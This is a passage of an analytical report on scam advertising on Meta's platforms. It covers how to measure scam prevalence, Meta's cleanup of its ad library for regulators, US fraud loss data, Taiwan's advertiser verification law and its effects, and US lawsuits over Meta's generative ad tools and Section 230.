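The most useful single figure would be the share of impressions that were scams:

**Scam share = scam impressions in a random sample ÷ all impressions in the sample**

Meta publishes this kind of figure, which it calls prevalence, for some other harms. In the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21%. The overview of Meta's enforcement report for that quarter gives no such figure for scam ads. Meta said in March that it was only beginning to share data on scams and that future reports would be more comprehensive.

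The sample has to consist of impressions, not ads. In Gen's data, scam ads were 31% of the ads but 2.8% of the impressions. If the true share is 2.8%, a random sample of about 11,600 impressions would estimate it to within 0.3 percentage points 95% of the time. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.8% to 2.5% would take about 45,000 impressions from each period. Ali and colleagues classified more than 32,000 ads by hand on an academic budget, so Meta should be able to classify samples of this size.

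Labeling is the harder part. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of honest ads, a true scam share of 2.8% will look like 3.8%. Reviewers would need to visit each ad's landing page and preferably check the ad again some weeks later, when a fake shop's customers have begun to complain. Changes in labeling can also shift the results. Meta's prevalence figure for nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and procedures. A company that labels its own sample could, deliberately or not, lower its measured scam share in the same way, so someone outside the company should do the labeling.

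Researchers could also use such a sample to study amplification if each impression came with a record of whether a generative tool wrote the ad, how many variants were in the test, and how much of the test had already run. They could then compare the first impressions in each test, before results had shifted the budget, with the later ones. If the deceptive share rose over the course of the tests, that would be fairly direct evidence that testing favors deception.

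### What EU records contain

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each ad in a public repository while it runs and for a year afterward. Under Article 39, the repository must include the ad itself, the party it was presented for, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria, and how many people it reached in each EU country. Reach is considerably more informative than a count of removed ads. SecurityBrief UK reports that Debunk.org put total reach at 2.34 billion for the roughly 5.9 million ads tied to the pages it had reported, or about 400 per ad. This total counts a person again for each ad they saw.

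The same article also makes fraud harder to research. When a platform removes an ad for being illegal or breaking its rules, the repository must leave out the ad's content, the advertiser and the payer, and give the reason for the removal instead. This prevents the repository from displaying scams to the public, but it also removes the wording and pictures that researchers would want to compare. Auer and colleagues searched for typical phrases and still found many ads that Meta had removed, so Meta apparently doesn't delete all of this content at once.

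Article 39 doesn't require a platform to record whether AI wrote or drew the ad, whether the platform's own tool did so, or how many variants it tested. Because Meta's library gives only one reach figure for all versions of an ad, a researcher can't tell how many people saw a deceptive version rather than an honest one.

The EU also runs a database of moderation decisions, the DSA Transparency Database. When a platform restricts content, it must usually send the affected user a statement of reasons. Online platforms other than small businesses submit these statements to the database. Each statement gives the type of restriction, the rule or law involved, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. The database has a category for scams and fraud, so anyone can count these decisions and compare companies.

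Any mention of automation in these statements refers to how the platform moderated the content, not how somebody made it. Platforms can select "synthetic media" as the content type, but this doesn't identify the tool or show whether there was one AI-written variant or hundreds. The law doesn't require platforms to state whether the content was a paid ad or how many people saw it. It also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons. Mass-produced scam ads may fit that description, so the database could be missing the ads most relevant to this report.

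### How Meta cleaned its ad library

A Reuters story in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describes how Meta's staff improved the results outsiders got when they searched its ad library for scams.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about ads for investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements, some of them made with AI. Internal documents show that Meta feared Japan would require it to verify every advertiser. It also realized that the regulators were searching its ad library as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams.

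Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They repeated these searches and deleted the apparent scams from both the library and Meta's platforms. The aim, according to the documents, was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Staff were trying to change what they called the "prevalence perception" of scam ads. After a few months, their searches found fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared.

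Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for the US, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil, Thailand and other markets, with a list of likely search terms for each country. It also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which hides ads Meta has already blocked. When an ad appears in a new search, Meta's systems now check it again for violations. Managers also proposed removing keyword search, but Meta worried about how regulators would react and decided against it. Stone said Meta is not considering the idea.

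Stone defended the cleanup by saying that removing scam ads from the library isn't misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Deleting a scam ad protects the people who would otherwise have seen it, as Stone says, but his inference from fewer scam ads in the library to fewer on the platform is much weaker. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the same searches find nothing, but 9,000 scam ads are still running. The total falls by even less if the fraudsters reword and repost the deleted ads, which a generative tool makes easy. For example, an ad can replace "guaranteed profit", one of the phrases that made scams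 easy to find, with "steady weekly income", which Meta's own software suggested for Horwitz's test ad.

The practice makes the library less useful for measuring scams. The number of results for a well-known scam phrase now depends on how thoroughly Meta has searched for that phrase, as well as on how many scams there are. Counts from before and after the switch to active ads aren't comparable unless the researcher changes the setting. A search can also set off a new check, so a second researcher who repeats it may find fewer scams than the first, even if neither made a mistake.

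A regulator could measure how much this matters by compiling two similar lists of scam phrases, searching for one regularly and leaving the other unused for six months. If the first list's results fall much further than the second's, most of the improvement is in the searches rather than on the platform. Sampling ads at random from the library instead of by keyword would also avoid the problem, though it could still miss very short-lived ads.

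### Reported losses in the US and UK

Loss data are free of some of these problems because no platform controls them. The main US source is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In April 2026, it published the losses people had reported from scams that began on social media.

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million | |
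| 2021 | $789 million | +202% |
| 2022 | $1.2 billion | +52% |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion | +25% |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | +27% |
| 2025 | $2.1 billion | +11% |

Losses grew eightfold in five years, but the fastest growth came before Meta released its text generation tool in November 2023, so generative ads are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The tools may still have contributed, since losses might have leveled off without them. The slowdown in 2025 may not be real, because the FTC collected no reports during that year's 43-day government shutdown. Scaling up for the missing days gives about $2.4 billion, a rise of about 25%, though some victims probably reported later.

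More than 40% of those who lost money to a social media scam said it began when they ordered something they had seen in an ad, and most said the goods never arrived. People lost more money to investment scams, $1.1 billion, but the FTC says only that these often started with "an ad or post", so the published data don't give the dollar amount lost to ads. People reported losing more to scams that started on Facebook than on any other social platform, with WhatsApp and Instagram far behind.

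The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing $2.1 billion by 4.8% gives about $44 billion, which is probably too high an estimate of total losses, because people who lose their savings are presumably more likely to complain than people who lose $40.

Reported losses from all fraud reached $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Scams that started on social media thus accounted for about 13% of the money lost, although they made up 28% of the loss reports that named a contact method. An FTC official attributed the increase in total losses partly to a sharp rise in reports of losing $100,000 or more.

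The FBI's count is higher. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports just over a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), including about 453,000 for online fraud, with losses of more than $17.7 billion. Adding these losses to the FTC's would count some victims twice. IC3's costliest crime was investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, while goods or payments that never arrived cost $503 million. IC3 sorts these losses by type of crime, so its categories don't separate victims who clicked on an ad from those who answered a text message.

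For the first time, the FBI has also separated out complaints that mention AI. PPC Land reports 22,364 of them for 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints, probably because most of the money went to investment scams. The FBI, quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, says AI produces both fake celebrity endorsements and conversations with victims in these scams. The count depends on what victims noticed, so it leaves out those who didn't realize AI was involved and may include some who wrongly suspected it.

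A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023, according to Reuters. That was more than double the figure for all other social platforms combined. Singapore's police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. But a scam can involve a Meta product without involving an ad, for example when a fraudster sends a WhatsApp message or lists a nonexistent item on Facebook Marketplace. In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that users were exposed to 22 billion scam attempts without paid ads every day, compared with 15 billion scam ads.

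### Why losses don't isolate the effect of optimization

The money lost to scam ads is the product of three quantities:

**Losses = scam impressions × payments per impression × average loss per payment**

Optimization could increase the number of people who see a scam ad, by winning more auctions, and the share who pay, by finding people who are more likely to do so. The average loss per victim depends mostly on what happens after the click. A call center that gets better at extracting second and third deposits will raise losses even if its ads haven't changed, and this may partly explain the recent increase in losses above $100,000. The official data record only the product of these three factors, mixed with losses from scams that used no ads.

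The data also have no comparison group. Automated delivery handles nearly every ad on these platforms, and neither the FTC nor the FBI records whether the advertiser used a generative tool or how many variants it tested. Comparing years doesn't solve this, because cryptocurrency, chatbots, enforcement and people's willingness to report have also changed.

If banks and police asked victims for the ad or its web address, a platform could look up how it had written, tested and delivered that ad. Outside researchers could then compare losses per thousand impressions for ads made with and without generative tools. A difference wouldn't prove that the tools caused it, because the fraudsters who choose them may already be more skilled. A better test would randomize access to the tools, as Meta did in its AdLlama trial, and count complaints and refunds as well as clicks.

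## Advertiser verification and legal duties on platforms

Researchers can learn more about the causes of fraud from a new law than from yearly loss totals, because the law takes effect on a known date and applies in one country but not its neighbors. Taiwan is the best example because it required platforms to verify the identity of everyone advertising there, and Meta tested the effect.

### How Taiwan came to require verification

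In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. According to Horwitz, regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the regulators were not satisfied with the results. Because the law covers only financial ads, it does nothing about fake shops.

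Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 went much further. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide to the act, explains that since January 1, 2025, platforms have had to verify and disclose the identities of both the person who places an ad and the person who pays for it. The act first covered Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging service LINE. Platforms choose a verification method based on risk, such as a digital signature, a bank account comparison or a one-time password. These methods differ a lot in strength. A one-time password, for example, may show only that somebody controls a phone. Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* adds that platforms must recheck the information at least four times a year.

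When the police or another authority reports a suspected scam ad, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. The platform must also suspend the advertiser's account for a reasonable period and give the police the advertiser's details.

According to Meta's internal documents, regulators in Taiwan said they would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. They had also estimated that 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules, which implies total ad revenue of about $1.9 billion. Fines on about 10,600 ads would have equaled that revenue. In the worst week of 2024, government scans found 77,484 high-risk investment ads across the platforms they checked. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

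A fine this large reverses the reasoning behind Meta's 95% ban threshold. If turning away an unverified advertiser costs Meta $5,000 in lost revenue (an invented figure) and letting in a scam ad costs $180,000, refusing the advertiser is cheaper on average whenever the probability of fraud is above 2.7%.

The fines Taiwan imposed were much smaller. Focus Taiwan (2025) reports a fine of NT$15 million ($513,000) in June 2025 for 23 cases of incomplete advertiser information, or about $22,000 per case. Meta's fines for all of 2025 totaled about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* reports that opposition legislators complained in September 2026 that fines averaged only NT$31,000 (roughly $1,000) per case. The threat of large fines, rather than the fines themselves, seems to have persuaded Meta to comply.

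### Why one estimate is 29% and another 96%

In Meta's tests, mandatory verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters in late 2025 that stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports even larger falls.

| Source | What fell | Compared with | Fall |
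|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's tests | Scam ads in places that required verification | Before the requirement | Up to 29% |
| Ministry, late 2025 | Investment scam ads; impersonation ads | Not specified | 96%; 94% |
| Ministry, July 2026 | Investment ads found by its scans, from 77,484 to 388 a week | Peak in 2024 | 99% |
| Ministry, July 2026 | Impersonation ads found by its scans, from 38,139 to 670 a week | Peak in 2024 | 98% |

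Meta's figure of 29% and the ministry's figure of 96% could both be correct. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry's figures cover a longer period and include the effects of Taiwan's other measures. These included scanning ads with AI, enforcing the 24-hour removal rule and running a website where the public reports fraud, which had 542,082 confirmed reports by July 2026. If verification removed 29% of scam ads, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest to produce a total fall of 96%.

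Comparing later weeks with the peak exaggerates the fall, because the weeks after a record are usually lower even if nothing has changed. But that can't explain much of the drop from 77,484 to 388.

A more serious problem is that the Ministry of Digital Affairs counts the ads its own scans detect. The ministry said in September 2026 that it also gives platforms the fraud patterns it finds, and that they use these patterns to train their detection software. The platforms therefore get better at removing the ads the ministry looks for, but both could miss a new kind of scam. Meta's cleanup of its ad library in Japan distorted regulators' searches in a similar way, though in this case the government supplies the patterns deliberately and for a good reason.

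Meta's removals did not fall with the ministry's counts. The text of mashdigi's machine-translated article *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* gives the figure as 7.8 million for March 2024 to December 2025. By mid-July 2026 the total was 10.9 million. If both totals count the same thing, Meta removed about 360,000 ads a month in the first period and more than 400,000 a month afterward, or roughly 100,000 a week. The ministry's scans found about 1,000 scam ads a week in June 2026. This suggests that scammers keep submitting ads and that most of the improvement comes from catching ads rather than deterring scammers. But Meta may also have been searching harder or removing more copies of the same ads.

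Police data on losses don't depend on ad scans. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, citing the police dashboard, reports that fraud losses in November 2025 were NT$5.99 billion, 57% lower than in August 2024. According to mashdigi, fake-investment fraud cases and losses both fell by more than 70% over roughly the same period. In April 2026, total losses were 36% lower than a year earlier, but cases were only 13% lower, according to Washinmura's *MOI* (2026), a summary of an Interior Ministry announcement.

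Losses can fall faster than cases because investment scams are a small share of cases but a large share of losses. Taipei Times (2025) reports that they made up 1,528 of the 13,673 cases in October 2025, but about NT$2.5 billion of the total losses, which exceeded NT$6 billion. The loss data are good evidence that investment fraud declined in Taiwan, but they don't show how much of the decline came from ad rules, since police and banks were also working against fraud.

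In a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the app Whoscall, summarized in GASA (2026), 82% of Taiwanese respondents still reported exposure to investment scams. The figure isn't limited to ads, so it doesn't contradict the ministry, but a 99% fall in detected ads doesn't mean that exposure to fraud fell by as much.

Singapore also requires advertiser verification. Scam cases there fell 27.6% in 2025, but cases of scammers impersonating government officials rose 123.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Advertiser verification can do little about such scams if they start with a phone call.

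Taipei Times (2025) reports that fake celebrity ads in Taiwan fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 by June 2025. That period includes both advertiser verification and the scanning and removal of ads, and the published figures are too sparse to show how much verification contributed. Taiwan's ministry could help settle this by publishing its weekly counts. A sudden drop around January 2025 would point to verification, while a steady decline from mid-2024 would point to scanning and removals.

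### Where the blocked ads went

Meta found in experiments that when Taiwan's rule stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people there, the same ads ran more often elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and harm would be rerouted in the same way.

This happens because a scammer can choose several countries for one campaign, and if the ads can't run in Taiwan, Meta's delivery system spends the budget in the others. Horwitz saw this on a small scale when Meta's system would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore for his test ads, so they ran only in other countries.

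A national result therefore overstates the global one:

**Global fall in scam impressions = national fall − impressions displaced to other countries**

Suppose Taiwan has 1 million scam impressions a week and verification prevents 290,000 of them. If 80% of those reappear in other countries, the global total falls by only 58,000. If impressions cost half as much in those countries and the scammers spend the whole unused budget there, they get 580,000 new impressions, and the global total rises by 290,000. The harm may still fall if people there lose less money per impression. The published documents say that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue, but they don't give a percentage.

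Displacement can also make the law look more effective than it is when researchers compare Taiwan with a similar place that has no such law. If scam ads fall 29% in Taiwan and displacement raises them by 3% in the comparison country, the law appears to have reduced them by 32 percentage points.

Meta's staff concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", the company would mostly be moving scams to other countries. They also warned that a crackdown in one country could prompt regulators in newly affected countries to follow. Meta's automated system found new audiences for the blocked ads without the scammers having to do anything. This is some of the clearest evidence on how ad delivery can amplify fraud, though it involves no AI-written text.

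Scammers can also move to other channels. According to mashdigi, Meta warned in December 2025 that they were switching from ads to private messages in which they pose as someone the victim knows. Meta has an interest in saying that its ad controls work, but such a shift would help explain why the number of fraud cases in Taiwan has fallen much less than the losses.

### What verification costs and what it misses

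Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could eventually cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue. According to the documents, Meta could introduce verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates.

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. At $20, the estimated $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate presumably includes many short-lived accounts or large costs besides the fee. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the company rejected this vendor because its process took too long. Meta's managers also worried that fewer businesses might buy its paid verified badge, which costs as much as $349.99 a month, if everyone had to be verified.

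Part of the 4.8% would be revenue from fraud, which Meta shouldn't have been earning. Staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. A 2022 analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. But verification would also deter some honest small businesses, which would give up when asked for documents.

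A $20 verification check alone would not deter many fraudsters, since the scammer in the earlier auction example would earn back the cost after six victims. Verification helps more if a ban also blocks the person's identity, because a banned fraudster then needs a new identity as well as a new account. This matters particularly for AI-written ads, because cheap ad variants make it easier to get past ad review but don't provide a new legal identity.

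Fraudsters can forge documents or borrow someone else's identity, and AI makes forgery easier. The Tech Transparency Project's 63 scam advertisers had supposedly passed Meta's identity checks for political ads. Stone therefore has a point in calling verification "not a silver bullet" that works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools", and the 29% estimate partly supports this. But these limits are a reason to keep verification and add other measures to it. In a November 2024 document, Meta's own staff called such checks "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

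Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's 90% target is a share of revenue, so the two figures aren't comparable. Google's rollout would be a useful test of whether verification reduces scams if the company published the share of ad impressions that were scams before and after.

Meta's internal playbook for dealing with regulators could also distort the evidence on verification laws. It advises staff to offer voluntary verification a year before they expect a law, ask for time to let it work, and six months later require it only of "new and risky" advertisers. If regulators still insist on verifying everyone, staff should ask for an extension. If the voluntary steps reduce fraud before a law takes effect, a simple before-and-after comparison will understate the law's effect. In July 2025, a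 Meta lobbyist reported that regulators in Hong Kong had agreed to a voluntary charter that did not include the verification of financial advertisers they had first wanted. Stone denies that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation.

### Duties elsewhere, and who pays the victim

Most laws on scam ads don't require platforms to verify every advertiser. They also differ in whether a victim can recover any money.

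| Law or system | Main duty of a platform | Who pays the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's 2024 act | Verify and name advertisers; remove reported scam ads within 24 hours | The advertiser, and possibly a platform that broke its duties |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | No refund scheme |
| New EU payment rules | Remove fraud it has been told about; check financial advertisers | The payment provider in some cases, which can then claim from the platform |
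| UK Online Safety Act and bank refund rules | Prevent fraudulent ads and remove them quickly | Banks and other payment firms, up to £85,000 per case |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams | A business that failed in its duties, usually after a complaint |
| Singapore's directives and codes | Take the specific measures the authorities order | Banks or telecom companies for some phishing scams |
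| US federal law | No general duty to verify advertisers | Usually nobody, if the victim authorized the payment |

In Taiwan, a platform that fails to remove a reported scam ad in time may share liability for victims' losses with the advertiser. This matters because the advertiser has often disappeared. But making a foreign platform pay may be difficult. The opposition legislator Lai Shyh-bao has proposed requiring platforms to set up a branch in Taiwan so that they can't avoid joint liability.

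The European Commission's preliminary findings of December 2026 name advertiser verification as one possible remedy for Meta, along with easier bulk reporting of scam ads, better training for reviewers and sharing warnings with banks. The Commission has not ordered Meta to verify advertisers. A fine on Meta under the Digital Services Act would not compensate victims.

The EU's new payment rules would give platforms a more direct financial reason to act. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that a payment provider must fully refund a customer scammed by someone posing as its employee, as long as the customer reports the fraud to the provider and the police. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) adds that providers without adequate fraud prevention will also have to refund other scams in which the victim authorized the payment. A provider that has refunded a victim can claim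 the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it.

The platform's liability therefore starts only once someone reports the fraud to it. Suppose an ad cheats ten people out of €1,000 each, and a bank reports it after the sixth. The platform could owe at most €4,000 of the €10,000, and nothing if it removes the ad promptly. Most of the scam ads in the Austrian study ran for only hours or days, so many would be gone before anyone reported them. AI-written variants could weaken the rule further if each one requires a separate report. Treating a report about one ad as covering the advertiser's whole campaign would avoid this.

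Platforms must also check that advertisers of financial services have permission to offer them or are exempt. This requirement resembles Taiwan's 2023 law and has the same gap for fake shops. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the rules by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The position then goes back to Parliament.

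In Britain, the sending and receiving payment firms normally split the cost of refunding a fraud victim, and the platform that showed the ad pays nothing toward it. The UK caps these refunds at £85,000 per case, while the EU has no cap, according to Binar, a company writing about the EU rules. Platforms separately face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties on fraudulent ads apply only to certain large services, and Ofcom, the regulator, has to classify those services and write codes of practice before it can fully enforce the duties.

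Australia's framework covers banks, telecom companies and digital platforms, but its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates that industry. A victim can complain to an ombudsman and seek compensation from more than one business, so a platform could have to share the loss with a bank, unlike in Britain. But the victim has to show that a business failed in its duties.

Singapore's police can order a platform to take specific measures against scams and seek a fine if it refuses. The authorities have required facial recognition to prevent impersonation of public figures, and they told Reuters they would broaden existing verification measures. Singapore's rules for sharing losses from phishing scams cover banks and telecom companies but not social media platforms.

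In the US, the proposed SCAM Act would require platforms to verify advertisers. The Securities and Exchange Commission has investigated Meta over ads for financial scams, according to Meta's documents, and several governments have sued the company. Federal law generally requires banks to refund transfers made without a customer's permission, but not payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making.

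### Whether any rule covers AI-made ads

Taiwan's act has the most specific rule. If an ad uses a person's likeness created with AI or deepfake technology, the advertiser must tell the platform and the ad must say so. The government enforced this rule in August 2026 by fining Meta NT$5 million, and fined it another NT$5 million for failing to deal properly with scam ads, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

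Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported web addresses within 24 hours, and that its "AI info" labels also cover ads in which it detects standard signals left by other companies' tools. But a scammer can use software that leaves no signal, or remove the signal before uploading the ad, and has no reason to disclose a deepfake. Meta can label the output of its own tools much more reliably, but scammers may not use those tools to make fake celebrity videos.

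The EU's AI Act also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, and it requires makers of AI tools to mark their output so that software can identify it. A New York law requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. These rules may help viewers recognize a fake celebrity but not a false offer. The promise of "a steady weekly income" that Meta's software wrote for Horwitz's test ad would not need a label under Taiwan's rule, because it is only text. If honest shops also use AI to make their pictures, viewers may learn to ignore the labels.

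None of these laws limits how many ad variants a platform may generate, or specifically requires it to check the claims in the variant that wins a test. The Digital Services Act comes closest because it allows regulators to demand changes to a platform's algorithms and advertising systems when these create serious risks. The Commission could therefore ask Meta to measure whether testing variants increases the share of deceptive ads, and to change the system if it does. The remedies the Commission suggested in December 2026 don't mention generative tools, variant testing or delivery.

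## Lawsuits over ad tools that help create and target scams

In the US, scam victims, impersonated people and some governments have sued over scam ads, and Meta is the main defendant. Many plaintiffs allege that Meta's tools helped write or improve the ads, because a platform that writes part of an ad may lose the legal protection it has for publishing ads written by others.

### What Section 230 protects

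In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an internet service, as the publisher of a user's libelous message because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. The ruling made it legally safer for a service not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this rule to scam ads in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024).

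An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. A service can therefore lose its protection by helping to create unlawful content. The Ninth Circuit's test is whether the service "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Under that test, the court found that Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, had helped develop allegedly discriminatory content because it made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, gave them a fixed list of answers, and displayed their preferences about housemates.

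A site keeps its protection if people merely misuse a neutral tool. For example, if a dating site asks every user about religion and marital status, and someone creates a fake, defamatory profile of a neighbor, the site is still protected because its questions did not make the profile defamatory.

If a fake shop selling televisions uploads an ad and Meta's software crops the picture, the cropping doesn't make the offer false. But if the software adds "free returns for 30 days" and the shop accepts no returns, Meta has written one of the false statements. It is less clear how to treat a case where the shop writes five lines and Meta's software, without adding any words, spends the budget on the most deceptive one because it draws the most clicks.

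The table lists the main cases with a known claim about Meta's role.

| Case | Central claim | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Calise | Meta broke its promise to act against scam ads | Meta's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit |
| Forrest | Meta's tools shaped ads that used his likeness | Judge penalized Meta over lost evidence, August 2026 |
| Bouck | Meta's AI wrote parts of ads for a stock scam | Judge dismissed it under securities law, June 2026 |
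| Daigneau; Irving | Meta's tools helped create and target similar stock scams | Judge dismissed both on the same ground, July 2026 |
| Suddeth | Meta amplified a scam that impersonated financial advisers | Judge heard Meta's second request for dismissal, August 2026 |
| Santa Clara County | Meta facilitated scam ads while claiming to fight them | County sued in May 2026 |
| Dassanayake | Meta's tools refined and targeted crypto scam ads | Plaintiffs sued on September 3, 2026 |
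| Rhode Island | Meta helped create and deliver scam ads while claiming to fight them | State sued on October 22, 2026 |
| Evans | Meta's tools built crypto scam ads and aimed them at victims | Plaintiff sued on November 10, 2026 |

### When the platform writes part of the ad

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over ads that used his likeness to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit* reports that Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. Forrest alleges that Meta has the final say over how the finished ads look, and that its generative AI tools steer them toward versions that draw more responses. Pitts considered Meta's role in making the ads a factual dispute he could not settle at that stage.

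The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock, sell their own shares and leave other buyers with the loss. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led the victims to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. Some ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used three specific Meta tools. Flexible Format selects the images, layout and placement, Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's pictures and text, and Advantage+ Creative generates new ones. The plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

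On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that Section 230 would not protect Meta if these allegations were true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers supplied all the offending content. Seeborg pointed to Horwitz's test ad for Reuters, for which Meta's software wrote a line about a "proven system". He wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta", even though the tool would not have produced such a line without a scammer's prompt.

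At this stage, a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that Meta's tools wrote any of the Subramanian ads. The 86 variations don't prove it either, since a scammer can produce variations by hand or with other software. Horwitz's test shows only that the tool could write this kind of claim.

The plaintiffs also accused Meta of aiding and abetting fraud, which required them to show that Meta knew about the fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer that knowledge from Meta's own ad review, because the ads were "facially ridiculous". The Subramanian ad offered free stock tips and daily returns three to four times what US shares earn in an average year. Meta replied that its review relied heavily on software. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software.

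Two law professors criticized this part of the ruling. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objected that it penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review, which creates an incentive much like the one Congress tried to remove in 1996. She also asked how victims could reasonably have relied on such an obviously false ad. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thought Seeborg dealt superficially with when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg's reasoning would help few victims of fake shops, because those shops' ads often look ordinary.

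On June 11, less than three months after the Bouck plaintiffs' success, Seeborg dismissed their case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, which bars many state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by attributing false statements to Meta, but this made their suit a securities case. Seeborg reasoned that the claims would have failed anyway if the statements had not affected the plaintiffs' purchases.

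In July another judge dismissed the Daigneau and Irving cases on the same ground. Investors in those two schemes lost nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The securities law should not block a suit over a television that never arrived, or Forrest's suit over the use of his likeness.

### When the platform only delivers the ad

Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta on the same day that he first let Bouck proceed. The plaintiffs, financial advisers whom scammers had impersonated in a similar scheme, argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. In passages that Goldman quotes, Seeborg called this theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He conceded that Meta's tools "may well have played a role in the success of the ploy", but said that the scammers alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and lie about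 their endorsements.

He was following earlier Ninth Circuit decisions. In one, a website recommended discussion groups to a man who then bought what he thought was heroin from another user and died of fentanyl poisoning. The court held that the recommendations were neutral tools. In April 2026 it also ruled for Meta in a suit by Rohingya refugees who alleged that Facebook's design encouraged content that incited violence in Myanmar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Spared From Suit Alleging It Spurred Myanmar Violence* (2026). Outside the Ninth Circuit, a federal judge in Baltimore held in June that Section 230 protected Meta in a case over fraudulent real estate ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

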